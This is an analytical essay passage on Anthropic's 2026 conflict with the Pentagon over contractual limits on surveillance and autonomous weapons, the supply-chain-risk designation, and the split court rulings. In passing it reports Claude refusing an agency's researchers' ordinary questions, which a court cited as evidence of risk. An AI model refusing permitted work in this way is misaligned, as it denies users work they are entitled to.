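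The promise achieved something before Anthropic withdrew part of it. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But those laws mainly require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and don't require anyone to pause when a competitor won't. Anthropic withdrew only the part of its promise that its rivals had not adopted.

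### Two limits on military use

Anthropic's limits on military use were terms in its contracts. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, letting it use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. But the terms always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called this "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with the model and had no technical way to block prohibited uses.

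At first the Pentagon didn't mind. It gave Anthropic top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it demanded that Anthropic remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could kill, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

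On 24 February 2026, the day the new scaling policy took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. On 26 February, Amodei said that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".

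On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on non-military work. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic estimated that if all these measures took effect, its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients would fall by 50–100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The government offered no evidence against those figures. Anthropic has avoided much of that loss so far because Lin blocked the broadest measures in the spring.

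The order also describes an offer of flexibility that backfired. According to Pentagon official Emil Michael, Anthropic said in December that the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Michael later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. A limit without exceptions would have been harder to portray as a veto.

### Two courts, two answers

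The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

In California, Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. One of the laws concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic was not an adversary. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company a security risk, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. But Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

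The federal appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the judges calling Anthropic's refusal the impetus for that designation. On 25 September they upheld it by two votes to one, a ruling covered in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

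This second law covers the risk that "any person" may interfere with a system, and the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

As evidence of risk, the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and an objection that Anthropic had supposedly raised to a military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had found both unconvincing. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem promptly. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.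 The dissenting judge in Washington thought the second law also required malicious intent.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. For now, agencies cannot enforce the government-wide ban or the ban on all business with defence contractors. But the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own contracts and order its contractors to remove Claude from their work on those contracts.

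A supplier that insists on a use limit normally risks losing only that sale. If the Washington ruling stands, the supplier also risks losing sales to the customer's other contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Seventeen former national security officials argued in a court filing that no company could promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

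The case also complicates the usual advice on enforcement, because a research group that sells to armed forces may have to choose between a limit it can enforce and a limit the buyer will tolerate. Goodfire could cut people off from Ember. Anthropic had no such power over the Pentagon, and it did better in California for that reason. The Pentagon first justified the designation by claiming that Anthropic might shut Claude down or alter it during an operation. It had to abandon that claim when the evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to the model once the Pentagon was running it.

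### Why the military limits held

| Limit | Wording | Who could change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's sale term (2014) | Broad; text unpublished | Probably Google and DeepMind's former owners | Google now supplies the Pentagon |
| Google's AI Principles (2018) | Fairly specific | Google | Google dropped the bans in 2025 |
| Anthropic on the frontier (2023) | A wish, with no test | Anthropic | Anthropic competes at the frontier |
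| Anthropic's pause (2023) | Conditional, with thresholds that proved hard to measure | Anthropic's board | Anthropic made it depend on competitors in 2026 |
| Anthropic's military limits | Two named uses | Anthropic and the Pentagon, by agreement | Anthropic kept them and lost its Pentagon contracts |

None of these limits bound rivals, but that mattered much more for some limits than for others. Anthropic meant its pause to reduce the total risk from AI, and rivals who carry on can cancel much of the benefit. Its military limits had the more modest aim of keeping Claude out of work it could not do safely, which they achieve even if every other company sells to the Pentagon without restrictions. Google's bans were of the same kind, so competition gave Google a reason to want military business but did not make the bans pointless.

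Precise wording helped Anthropic, though it did not keep Google's principles in place. Anthropic's military limits named particular acts, as the Broad Institute's ban on sterile seeds did. Because there were only two limits, Anthropic could concede nearly everything else the Pentagon asked for. DeepMind's 2014 term covered all military and intelligence work, so it did not allow such a compromise.

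Anthropic's leaders could have given way by signing a contract, as Google's did, so the power to change the limits does not fully explain why Anthropic kept them. No court, regulator or shareholder made its leaders refuse. They had tied their reputation to the limits, since Amodei had called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons in a January essay. Keeping the limits also threatened only part of Anthropic's revenue, whereas a long pause would have threatened the whole business. The same leaders weakened one promise and kept another within days, so the military limits depend on their judgement of what each promise is worth.

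The limits also probably did not prevent the uses Anthropic objected to. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon and claimed that the agreement protected the same limits, but according to Turner some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Google accepted a statement of intent without a veto. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic partly because he had other suppliers, and he told the company so.

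Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, but their employers supplied the Pentagon anyway. If the leading developers had refused together, the Pentagon would have had much less bargaining power, although competitors who agree to turn away a customer may break antitrust law. Congress could bind all developers by prohibiting the two uses, and the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" would then no longer cover those uses.
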